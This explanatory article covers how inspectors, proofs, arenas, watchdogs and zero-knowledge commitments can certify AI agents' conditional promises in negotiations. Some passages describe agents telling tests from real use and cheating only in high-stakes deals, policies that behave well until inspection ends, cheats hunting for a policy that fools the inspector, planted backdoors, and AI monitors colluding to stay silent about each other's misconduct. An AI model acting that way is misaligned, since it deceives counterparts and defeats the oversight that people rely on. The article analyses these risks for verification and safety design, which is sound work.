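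The failed test above meets the condition. The two policies that pass respond to any given verdict with opposite actions, so an agent can switch between cooperating and defecting and still pass. The two that fail are "always cooperate" and "always defect", so an agent that fails can also choose either action without changing its verdict. In the first example, only one policy passes, and an agent can't alter it without failing. Both inspectors publish one bit, but cooperation depends on whether every change that would tempt an agent also changes its verdict.

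This is a serious problem for black-box testing, in which an inspector runs a policy on test inputs and observes only its behaviour. Suppose an inspector tests a purchasing agent in 1,000 simulated negotiations, all over contracts worth less than $10,000. An agent that keeps its promises in small deals but breaks them in $1 million deals would get the same verdict as an honest one. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter cheating only if an agent cannot tell test inputs from those in the real interaction. They relate this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise when someone is testing them.

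### How cooperation changes with transparency

Under partial transparency, agents may have a rough idea of their counterpart. Duclaux and colleagues studied these cases with eight short programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two always play the same action, four simulate their counterpart against other programs, and two search for proofs. The payoffs were 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating against a defector.

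The researchers adapted each program to act on a belief about which program it faces. It cooperates if, under that belief, the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with meets a threshold, which they called the caution level. At a caution level of 0.8, for example, that probability must be at least 80 per cent.

The beliefs came from two kinds of blurred signal. Both gave most weight to programs similar to the real counterpart, but one measured similarity by how programs behave and the other by how their code is written. Duclaux and colleagues defined the transparency level, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the signal removes. They raised it in steps of 0.01 and computed all equilibria at each step. They also simulated how populations with random starting mixtures of programs evolve.

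For each caution level of 0.5 or more that they tested, full cooperation became possible at a particular transparency level and remained possible at every higher one:

| Caution level | Transparency needed, signal based on behaviour | Transparency needed, signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
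| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With the behavioural signal and a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but a fully cooperative equilibrium also appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges, where they cycled and cooperated about 20 per cent of the time.

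These exact thresholds are tentative because they come from eight small programs and depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, namely how long certain proofs have to be. Under the opposite assumption, the programs still cooperate at high transparency, but some cooperative equilibria also appear at low transparency and disappear as transparency rises.

Cautious agents don't always need to know everything about each other to cooperate. They did in this experiment because the blurred signals always left some probability on the wrong programs. Suppose instead that an inspector reported only whether an agent was running one particular program, the one that cooperates if it can prove that the other agent will. This verdict would remove about 18 per cent of the uncertainty by the same measure, since a fail would not distinguish between the other seven programs. But a pass would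 identify the program with certainty, and any agent that switched to another program would fail and face defection. Two copies of that program could therefore cooperate even at a caution level of 1.

### Comparing policies with each other

An inspector can also compare two policies with each other instead of checking each against an approved standard. Oesterheld and colleagues studied games in which each policy receives a single number that measures how different it is from its counterpart. Their practical reason was that two neural networks could not read each other in full unless at least one took in a network with at least as many parameters as itself. They knew of no project that had successfully trained general-purpose networks to do this.

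In the main example, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each principal chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

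If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, the reported difference never exceeds 1 and both agents always cooperate. Suppose one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that its agent will sometimes defect. The gap is now 0.1, which raises the difference reported to both agents. That principal's agent defects 20 per cent of the time, because its threshold has fallen and the reported difference has risen. Its counterpart, whose threshold is still 1, defects 10 per cent of the time. In this game, defecting always raises an agent's payoff by 1 and lowers its counterpart's by 3, so the principal that lowered its threshold gains 0.2 from its own agent's defections and loses 0.3 from the other agent's. Its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, and falls further if it lowers the threshold more.

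Comparison may also help rule out the lopsided outcomes that the folk theorem allows. Oesterheld and colleagues considered symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. They assumed that the measure treats both players alike, that copies appear at least as similar as any other pair, and that a high reported difference reveals little about a policy. Under these assumptions, they proved that an equilibrium must give both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for both. Roughly, a player with the lower payoff could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

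They also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation in a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating is itself a complicated function to learn. Full mutual cooperation scored −1 and full mutual defection −5. When two networks started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other, they generally defected, with an average score of −5.26 over 26 runs. The researchers then pretrained the networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random policies. With pretraining, 26 out of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully right after pretraining but lost some of this cooperation as they adapted to each other.

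Language models sometimes respond to a similarity score without any such training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models how similar it was to its counterpart, from 0 to 100 per cent, and had it play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma ten times at each level. Six models always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent, at a similarity score of 80 per cent, and fell to zero at the highest scores.

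Many of the models that cooperated weren't reasoning about commitments but treated the score as the probability that the counterpart would make the same choice, and calculated that cooperating was therefore the better choice. This reasoning is controversial because a player's choice may be evidence about what a similar player will do without influencing it. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the controversy by looking at the principals, who choose policies before the comparison takes place. If a principal submits a different policy, this causes a change in the number its counterpart receives.

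### How accurate the inspector must be

Real inspectors make mistakes. A false fail ends cooperation between honest agents, while a false pass lets a cheat exploit an honest agent. The payoffs determine how many mistakes inspectors can make before cooperation breaks down.

Suppose both verdicts are public and an honest agent cooperates only if both are passes. An honest agent that the inspector wrongly fails knows its counterpart will defect, so it defects too and avoids the payoff of 0. Let e be the probability of a false fail and f the probability of a false pass, and suppose the inspector's errors on the two agents are independent. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection.

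Two honest agents both pass with probability (1 − e)², so each expects

P + (1 − e)²(R − P).

The most profitable way to cheat is to defect every time. A cheat passes with probability f and its honest counterpart passes with probability 1 − e, so the cheat expects

P + f(1 − e)(T − P).

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Subtracting P from both and dividing by 1 − e gives

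f ≤ (1 − e)(R − P) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and a false-fail rate of 10 per cent, f can be as high as 0.45, which means the inspector can miss almost half of all cheats. If the temptation to cheat alone rises from 5 to 101, the limit falls to 0.018, and the inspector has to catch more than 98 per cent of cheats. An inspector that works well for small trades may therefore be useless for a deal in which cheating once is very profitable.

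When the stakes are high, it can make sense for the inspector to be very strict. If it failed half of all honest agents, three out of four honest pairs would fail to cooperate. But the limit on f in the high-temptation case would fall only to 0.01, and honest agents would still average 1.5, compared with 1 if nobody cooperated. The extra strictness would be worthwhile if it reduced false passes from, say, 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

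The relevant false-pass rate is the rate for the policy most likely to fool the inspector, since a cheat will look for that policy. The average rate over ordinary bad policies could be far too low. Repeated attempts also raise a cheat's chance of passing. If a cheat passes 20 per cent of the time and can privately try four times with independent results, it has a 59 per cent chance of passing at least once. With the original payoffs, that is too high for cooperation to hold, even if honest agents never fail.

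*Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2015) gives a similar bound for players who each receive a private, unreliable signal of whether the other is following the same code of conduct. Their payoffs are 6 for defecting against a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If p is the chance of a false alarm and q the chance of detecting a different code, cooperation requires q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5. The formula above gives the same condition for these payoffs, with p = e and q = 1 − f.

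Block and Levine also showed that repetition greatly reduces the accuracy needed. With no false alarms, a single encounter requires a detection rate of at least 20 per cent. When the players meet T times and can punish earlier defections, the requirement falls to 1/(4T + 2), or about 2.4 per cent for ten encounters. Players can observe and punish defection in any round but the last, so the signal only has to deter it in that round.

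Agents may also doubt that their counterpart will cooperate even when everything goes well. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) includes this doubt in a model meant to explain why people cooperate with strangers. A player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. The player believes that the other will cooperate with probability β, but that with probability α the other will notice a plan to defect and defect in response. Cooperating is rational only if αβb > c. If the benefit is three times the cost and the player is 90 per cent confident that the other will cooperate, a detection rate above 37 per cent is enough. If the player is only 50 per cent confident, the rate must exceed 67 per cent.

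### Verified collusion

All these results concern payoffs to the agents and their principals. The same verdicts can help agents cooperate at the expense of everyone else.

Duclaux and colleagues treat the cooperation in their experiments as an example of this danger. Some AI safety methods have one system monitor another or argue against it. If two such systems would both benefit from neither reporting the other's misconduct, but each would be tempted to report, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means staying silent. An inspector that could certify the commitment "I will stay silent if you do" would remove the distrust that the safety method depends on.

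Human cartels have paid outsiders to help them. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for producers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. It also collected and supplied their sales data and offered to mediate when tensions arose. The European Commission fined it €174,000 for each of two cartels. AC-Treuhand argued that the law did not apply to it because it did not sell the products. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument and found that the consultancy's services were directly linked to negotiating the cartels' agreements and monitoring members' compliance. An inspector that knowingly certified a price-fixing commitment between AI agents might face similar liability.

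Keeping the agents' information private does not protect outsiders, and can make collusion easier. Members of cartels in plasterboard and copper plumbing tubes reported their individual figures to a trusted intermediary, which returned only aggregate statistics. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) shows that firms can sometimes sustain higher profits this way, because detailed information about the others would help each firm find more profitable ways to cheat. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) examines an intermediary, such as a shared pricing algorithm, that observes demand or costs and discloses to competing firms only the information that will maximise their joint profit. In some conditions, the resulting prices are higher than a monopolist would charge.

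Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers of safety methods should control how much AI systems can learn about one another. Limiting the total information may not be enough. In their experiments with blurred signals, agents with a caution level of 0.8 needed a transparency of about 0.5 to cooperate fully, but a verdict aimed at the right program could support the same cooperation at 0.18. To prevent collusion, a designer therefore also has to control which promises the systems can have certified and who certifies them.

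## What can an inspector establish about a policy?

A one-bit verdict supports cooperation only if the inspector can tell compliant policies from noncompliant ones. How well it can do this depends on what the agents want it to certify and how they have written their policies. An inspector can verify some promises by running a policy twice, but for others nobody has a method that works on a large neural network.

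### An inspection from start to finish

Suppose a seller's agent promises to ship goods within five days if the buyer pays on time. The buyer wants an inspector to certify that promise, and the seller wants to keep its pricing rule private.

The two sides first have to agree on a definition of the property that is precise enough to check mechanically. For example, "ships within five days" does not specify whether weekends count or what happens if only part of the payment arrives. A precise property can still be the wrong one to check. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching proofs of compliance to agents' actions, but warns that such a proof does not show that the rule was well chosen. If the rule covers shipping dates but not the contents of the box, a seller that ships empty boxes on time will pass the check.

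Rounding errors can also affect verification results. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this annual contest for verification software used to allow a small numerical tolerance. In principle, one tool's proof that a network had a property and another tool's counterexample could therefore both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property exactly, on a specified version of the software.

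Each principal then submits its policy, including everything that affects how the agent behaves. For an agent built on a language model, this means the network's weights, its standing instructions, its tools and memory, and the settings that control randomness. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled a model's answers to a single prompt at two values of temperature, the setting that makes output more or less random. They found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. An inspector that tests the right network at the wrong temperature is certifying a different policy. (Whether the principal goes on to run the version it submitted is a separate problem.)

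The examination needs to run on an isolated machine, so that the policy can't send anything out, and with a limit on computing time. Some examinations will reach that limit without an answer, and the parties should decide beforehand how to count them. Counting them as fails penalises honest agents with complicated policies, while counting them as passes gives dishonest agents a reason to submit policies too tangled to analyse.

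An inspector's verdicts can reveal private details of a policy. If a buyer knows that the seller's lowest acceptable price is a whole number from 1 to 128, and can choose what the inspector checks, it can ask whether the seller's agent would ever accept 64 or less, then halve the remaining range after each answer. Seven verdicts reveal the exact price. The parties should therefore fix the list of questions before anyone submits a policy. Explaining a failed check is also risky, because the obvious explanation is an input on which the policy breaks its commitment. Publishing that input exposes a weakness in the policy, and showing it only to the principal helps a dishonest principal patch that case and try again.

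Finally, the inspector deletes its copy and any logs that would let someone reconstruct the policy. The principal has little way of checking this, since the inspector could have kept another copy. Deletion also destroys evidence, so if the seller later ships late, the buyer can't tell whether the inspector made a mistake or the seller ran something else. The inspector could keep a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. If the seller produced the file in a dispute, anyone could use the hash to check that it was the one the inspector saw.

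### From single actions to intentions

The difficulty of the examination depends mostly on how many situations the promise covers.

| Promise | What the inspector has to check |
|---|---|
| This payment is below $10,000 | 1 action |
| The agent cooperates after a pass and defects after a fail | 2 inputs |
| The agent plays tit for tat throughout a ten-round game | 1,023 histories |
| The agent keeps its promise whatever the counterpart writes in a message of 100 tokens | About 10⁴⁷⁰ messages |
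| The agent is negotiating in good faith | No agreed list of cases |

A single action is easiest to verify because the inspector doesn't need to see the policy. But a conditional commitment also covers situations that have not arisen, and the inspector needs the policy to check what the agent would do in them.

If there are only a few possible situations, the inspector can test the policy in all of them. In a one-shot game where the policy's only input is a pass or a fail, two runs show everything it does, even if a huge neural network computes the answer. A ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma has 1,023 situations to test, because the counterpart's earlier moves can form 1 sequence before the first round, 2 before the second, 4 before the third and so on up to 512 before the tenth. This method works only if the policy is not random and has no other input. A policy with access to a clock, for example,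 could behave well until the inspection was over.

An agent that negotiates in ordinary language has too many possible inputs for any computer to work through. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens.

Intentions are also difficult to verify because no list of inputs and correct outputs defines good faith. An agent may keep every small promise because it is honest or because it is waiting for a deal large enough to be worth cheating on. If an inspector could check every input, the counterpart wouldn't need to ask about intentions, since it would know what the agent would do in the large deal. Principals are therefore better off replacing "good faith" with specific promises about behaviour wherever they can.

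### Rice's theorem and its limits

No inspector can correctly judge every program against every promise. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which covers properties of the outputs a program gives for its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No inspector can always tell whether a program cooperates after a pass. Suppose one could. For any program M, we could then write a negotiator that first runs M and cooperates once M has finished. If M runs forever, the negotiator never acts, so the inspector's verdict on the negotiator would reveal whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

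Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the theorem to AI to show that no program can determine, for an arbitrary AI system, whether its outputs will always meet a given standard. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stresses that the theorem rules out an algorithm that decides every case, but particular cases may still be decidable. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text. For example, anyone can determine whether a machine's description has at most 100 states by counting them, as *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes. An inspector can likewise always tell whether a submitted program is identical to an approved one.

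An inspector can also accept only policies written in a restricted language, in which every program finishes and the inputs are finite. Whether a policy keeps the promise is then decidable, though checking it may still take too long. Ordinary neural networks finish after a fixed amount of computation, but Melo and colleagues point out that an agent that runs a network in a loop until it meets some goal may never stop. They suggest capping the number of steps.

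With a less restricted language, the inspector can search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that a policy keeps the promise, and fail the policy if it finds none. If the proof system proves only true statements, this method never produces a false pass, though it does produce false fails. The principal could also be required to supply the proof, which is usually much easier to check than to find. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code.

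A third option is to build the policy so that the promise is easy to check. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that examines each output of a network and replaces any unacceptable one with an acceptable default. The seller's network could handle the whole negotiation while a few lines of ordinary code shipped the goods whenever payment had arrived and the deadline was near. The inspector would need to verify only those lines. This is probably the most practical way to certify a simple promise by a complicated agent, but it works only if the code can determine whether each action is allowed and every action the network takes passes through the code.

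### Proofs about code

Software engineers have proved important properties of real programs, including a compiler and the core of an operating system. Proofs about programs that reason about each other are harder. The computer-checked framework by Duclaux and colleagues is about 159,000 lines of Lean, although the eight programs in their main experiments are very short. Language models wrote most of the framework in about two months. Lean checks each theorem regardless of who wrote it, so this did not make the proofs less reliable.

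Eight programs can be paired in 36 ways, counting each program paired with itself. Duclaux and colleagues settled 34 of these pairings outright. The other two, which each pair the proof-searching program with one of the simulating programs, depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

A simpler program shows where the problem comes from. It searches for a proof that its opponent is one particular program, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against any other opponent the search fails, so the program cooperates. But a counterpart that cooperates only after proving that the program will cooperate must first prove that no proof exists within the program's length limit. Nobody knows whether that second proof would fit within the counterpart's own limit.

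An outside inspector has an advantage here because its limit can be higher than those of the programs it examines. Principals can also avoid the problem by writing policies that cooperate when a search succeeds, which are easier to certify than policies that cooperate when a search fails.

An inspector could also skip formal proof and have a language model read the code. In the test by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, the best model misjudged about one program in eight. Asking a model to reason step by step could make a large difference, raising the accuracy of the small model Mistral Small from 40 to 80 per cent. A language model's judgement might be good enough for small trades, but a cheat would write code specifically to mislead the model.

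### Verifying and testing neural networks

Most modern agents have no short program for an inspector to read. To check whether a neural network satisfies a property, verification software usually starts with a range of inputs and works through the network layer by layer to calculate limits on its possible outputs. If every output within those limits satisfies the property, the property holds for the whole range. If not, the software splits the range into smaller pieces and tries again, until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time.

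An annual competition shows how much neural network verification tools can prove. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes what the tools have to prove, and the 2026 competition used the same networks.

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | If the inputs lie in certain ranges, so does the prediction |
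| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after slight changes to pixels of a given image |

The largest network's 138 million parameters are a little misleading, because each proof covers only small changes to one image. The vision transformers are a better comparison for language models, which are also transformers. Their designers gave them only two or three layers so that the tools might be able to verify them. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger than these.

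The property in the first row has the same form as a conditional commitment. An inspector may therefore be able to verify such a commitment for a small network that takes a few numbers, such as a price, a quantity and a delivery date, and returns an offer. The competition's new specification language can also describe several networks at once, which an inspector would need for promises that depend on both agents. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that formal tools still work only on small networks, but predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for language models with billions of parameters.

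Until then, an inspector of a large model has to rely mainly on tests. If it samples n independent answers to the same prompt and none breaks the promise, the standard formula used by Nazeri and colleagues gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation, with 99 per cent confidence:

1 − 0.005^(1/n).

For 1,000 answers, the limit is about 0.5 per cent. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 5.3 million answers. These figures are for a single prompt, and testing that prompt cannot detect deviations on any other.

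An inspector with access to the network's internals can search for violations more efficiently. Nazeri and colleagues compared a model's internal activity during harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, and used the difference to steer the model towards harmful ones. They then added up the probabilities that the unsteered model assigned to the harmful answers they found. If an inspector found three answers that broke a promise, with probabilities of 0.002, 0.0005 and 0.0001, the agent would break its promise on that prompt at least 0.26 per cent of the time. This lower limit holds even if the inspector has misunderstood what the internal activity means. But the method can only justify failing an agent, not passing it, because finding no violations does not prove that there are none.

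### Behaviour planted to escape inspection

A dishonest principal could also hide behaviour in its network before the inspection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a network can plant behaviour in it that feasible tests will miss.

One response is to remove such behaviour without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the results. All three steps are right about 61 per cent of the time, so if the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common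 answer is almost certainly correct.

The method relies on a property of addition that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended it to tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear ones. This might include a pricing formula, but almost certainly not a conversation about contract terms.

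Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an inspector can learn which inputs trigger a hidden behaviour if that behaviour entered the network only through the labels on its training examples. The inspector needs full access to the network and as many labelled examples as were used in training. The training process has to learn the triggers from its examples, so the inspector can learn them by repeating the process. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no trigger that worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

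This helps a principal who worries that an outsider has tampered with its training data. It is much less useful to a counterpart who distrusts the principal, because a principal that trains its own network can alter the weights directly, which Kaneko's proof does not cover. The inspector would also need examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour, which a cheating principal has no reason to provide.

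### Sending a simple program to negotiate

Much of this difficulty comes from inspecting the agent itself. Vladimir Nesov, a writer on AI alignment, has proposed that each principal instead submit a separate negotiating program, written to be easy to understand. The programs run in a closed environment, called an arena, where they can read and reason about each other. The arena reveals only the verdict, so neither principal sees the other's program. The principals themselves can stay opaque, so even humans could use the procedure.

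Principals would have good reason to keep their programs simple, since a tangled program would lose deals with counterparts that search for proofs. The arena could also require programs to be written in a restricted language, which would avoid the problem raised by Rice's theorem.

How much stays private depends on what the verdict contains. Suppose the seller's program accepts 96 or more, the buyer's program pays up to 120, and the arena announces the midpoint, 108. The buyer knows its own limit, so it can double 108, subtract 120 and get 96, the seller's private minimum. The buyer also has a reason to understate its limit, since a program that would pay only 100 gets the goods for 98. If the parties instead agree on a price of 110 beforehand and the arena announces only "deal" or "no deal", the buyer learns only that the seller would accept 110, and neither side gains by misstating its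 limit.

The arena can establish what the programs will do, but not whether the information in them is true. A program may list its principal's costs as 100 when they are 80, and reading the code won't reveal the lie. A short program also can't negotiate the wording of a contract. The principals' more capable agents could do this first and then submit programs that contain only the final commitments. All of this assumes that the principals will honour the verdict.

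### A watchdog that both sides can read

In another proposal, two AI agents, Peter and Paul, build their inspector together. It is a watchdog program whose source code both can read, so neither has to rely on the other's account of what it does. Each gives the watchdog continuous access to its own code and values. Neither can see the watchdog's working memory, except for the part where it publishes results. The watchdog checks for patterns that its rules forbid and publishes either a warning or a statement that both agents are currently law-abiding.

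The watchdog can also report that it lacks the resources to analyse one party's code. Paul, for example, might have padded his code with useless comments to make it too long to read. Peter and Paul can then give the watchdog more computing power, or Paul can remove the padding. If neither happens, Peter stops trusting Paul.

Continuous access lets the watchdog detect changes in an agent's policy, which a single inspection cannot do. But a watchdog is easier to fool if Paul can read its code, because he can run a private copy on one version of his own code after another until he finds a harmful one that passes. This is easier if the watchdog checks for a list of forbidden patterns, because code with the same harmful effect can be written in many ways.

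Paul could even include a copy of the watchdog in his own code, calculate what it will report about him, and misbehave only if the report is favourable. Melo and colleagues use a program like this to explain why no inspector can judge every program correctly. The watchdog could be designed to clear only code it can fully analyse, but this would produce more false fails. It also needs access to both policies for as long as the agents deal with each other. It can't delete its copies during that time, so a single security flaw could expose both policies.

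## Can a cryptographic proof replace the inspector?

An inspector, an arena and a watchdog all have to read the policy. With cryptography, a principal can keep the policy on its own machine and instead publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the policy without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof that the fixed policy keeps the promise. Anyone can check the proof, and the result serves as the verdict.

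### Fixing a policy without showing it

The policies from the one-bit verdict game are small enough to work through by hand. Each has two bits, where 1 means cooperate and 0 means defect. The first bit is what the agent does if its counterpart passes, and the second is what it does if the counterpart fails. A counterpart passes if its own proof checks out. Agent A's policy is 1, 0.

The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Two numbers are public, g = 2 and h = 3. Both have order 11: their 11th power is 1 and no smaller power is, so exponents work modulo 11. To commit to a bit b, A picks a random exponent r and publishes

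C = g^b × h^r.

A's first bit is b = 1, and A picks r = 7. 3⁷ = 2,187 leaves a remainder of 2, so the commitment is 2 × 2 = 4.

Agent B learns nothing about the bit from this number. Since 4 is also 3³, a commitment to 0 with r = 3 would look the same. Every possible commitment fits both bits equally well, so even unlimited computing power would not help B choose between them.

A could cheat by finding that second exponent and later claiming that the bit was 0. But A would then know that g × h⁷ = h³, and could divide to find that g = h⁷. Finding such an exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem. Here anyone can solve it by trying 11 possibilities. Real systems that use this arithmetic work with numbers hundreds of digits long, and no published method can solve the problem fast enough at that size on an ordinary computer.

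### Proving that the policy cooperates

A now wants to show that 4 is a commitment to 1. If it is, dividing by g leaves a pure power of h, and here 4/2 = 2 = 3⁷. So A has to show that it knows an exponent r for which 3^r = 2. Such an exponent always exists, but if A had committed to 0, it could find the exponent only by solving the discrete logarithm problem.

A could simply publish the 7. For a single bit that would do no harm, but it would not work for a claim such as "at least one of these bits is 1", where revealing a bit gives away too much. The following proof extends to such claims. It is due to the cryptographer Claus Schnorr and takes three messages:

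1. A picks a random number, called a nonce, say 4. It sends 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12.
2. B sends a random challenge from 1 to 11, say 3.
3. A sends the nonce plus the challenge times r. That is 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which leaves 3 modulo 11.

B then checks that h raised to the response equals the first message times 2 raised to the challenge. The left side is 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. The right side is 12 × 2³ = 96, which leaves the same remainder, so B accepts.

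A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier, and the algebra guarantees that here. Soundness means that a cheat almost never succeeds. Suppose A could answer two different challenges after the same first message, with a response of 3 to challenge 3 and 6 to challenge 5. Subtracting gives 2r = 3 modulo 11, so r = 7. Anyone who can answer two challenges can therefore work out the exponent, and a prover who doesn't know it can prepare for at most one challenge in 11. With 128-bit challenges, the chance of cheating successfully is below 1 in 10³⁸. (The same subtraction exposes A's secret if A ever uses a nonce twice.)

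The third property is that B learns nothing more than the truth of the claim. Cryptographers show this by simulation, which means describing how B could have written the whole conversation alone. B picks the challenge and response first, say 5 and 4, and solves for the first message, 3⁴/2⁵ = 9. The messages 9, 5 and 4 pass the check, although B made them without using the number 7. Conversations made this way have exactly the same probabilities as real ones with an honest verifier, so B can work out nothing from a real one that it couldn't have worked out without A. The real conversation still convinces B because A had to send its first message before seeing the challenge.

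A record of the conversation wouldn't convince anyone else, since B might have made it up. A can solve this problem, and avoid the back-and-forth, by computing the challenge as a hash of the claim and A's first message. A can't predict the hash before fixing that message, so one published proof works for everyone.

### What the hidden half costs

B now knows that A cooperates with a counterpart that passes, but not what A does after a fail. A might have committed to 1, 1, which means that it always cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, B gets 3 by passing and cooperating. If B thinks there is a probability q that A always cooperates, failing and defecting brings it

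5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q

on average. That is more than 3 if q is above one half, so A's proof alone might not deter B.

B can reasonably guess that A would not cooperate with a defector in this game, because doing so would only hurt A. Guessing is riskier when carrying out a punishment would hurt the punisher, as when a seller threatens to abandon a sale that would still be profitable.

A can give a second proof for its other bit, which is 0. Suppose A committed to that bit with r = 5. The commitment is 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13. Since the bit is 0, this number is already a pure power of h, and A can prove that it knows the exponent as before, without dividing by g. B then knows that it would get at most 1 by failing, which restores the deterrent.

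But B now also knows the entire policy. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth using only when a policy contains something else, such as a pricing rule, that A can commit to bit by bit and leave out of both proofs. A can't keep the punishment secret, because a threat doesn't deter anyone who doesn't know about it.

### Committing to a hidden mechanism

Economists have a similar problem with mechanisms, which are rules that turn what people report into an outcome. An auction is a mechanism that turns bids into a winner and a price. The designer usually commits to a mechanism by publishing it, but this can reveal costs and other secrets. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, proved that publication is unnecessary. Their work first appeared in 2023. In their commit-and-run protocol:

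1. A public source supplies random numbers that nobody controls. The toy's g and h would come from this source, because if A chose them itself, it could make g a power of h that it already knew and open its commitments either way.
2. The designer publishes a commitment to the mechanism and a proof that the mechanism has certain stated properties. The players check the proof.
3. The players report their private information.
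4. If the mechanism involves chance, the public source supplies more random numbers.
5. The designer announces the outcome and proves that the committed mechanism produces it from those reports. The players check this proof too.

The designer never shows anyone the mechanism, even afterwards.

The protocol must meet four requirements, which depend on two chosen limits: K, the number of computing steps an attacker can perform, and ε, the highest acceptable chance that the attacker succeeds.

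- Implementing: a designer who follows the instructions always passes both checks, and the outcome is the one the mechanism prescribes.
- Committing: suppose a designer does anything at all within K steps. Except with probability ε, either a check fails or the outcome comes from a mechanism that has the stated properties and that the designer fixed before hearing any reports.
- Hiding: suppose an attacker sees the messages from step 2 and tries to tell which of two mechanisms with the stated properties lies behind them. Within K steps, the attacker's probability of naming the first mechanism can differ by at most ε between the two cases. The same holds for the messages of the whole protocol if both mechanisms give the same outcome for the players' reports.
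- Computationally unobtrusive: honest participants do nearly the same amount of work as they would with a published mechanism. Their work grows more slowly than any power of K or 1/ε, so they can raise an attacker's costs enormously at little cost to themselves.

Committing and hiding conflict, because the easiest way to prove that a rule hasn't changed is to show it. Canetti and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about which computing problems are hard, a protocol exists that meets all four requirements for any chosen limits on the mechanism's length, its running time and the attacker. The theorem covers every kind of mechanism, not only auctions. They prove it by showing how to turn any program that breaks the hiding or committing requirement into one that solves a supposedly hard problem.

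In their simplest example, a seller has a secret price, which is a whole number of thousands of dollars from 0 to 7. The seller chooses 6, which is 110 in binary, and commits to each of the three bits. In a slight change from the toy example, a commitment to 0 is a random power of g and a commitment to 1 is a random power of h. The buyer then states what the goods are worth to it. If that value is 6 or more, the seller opens the commitments and the two trade at 6.

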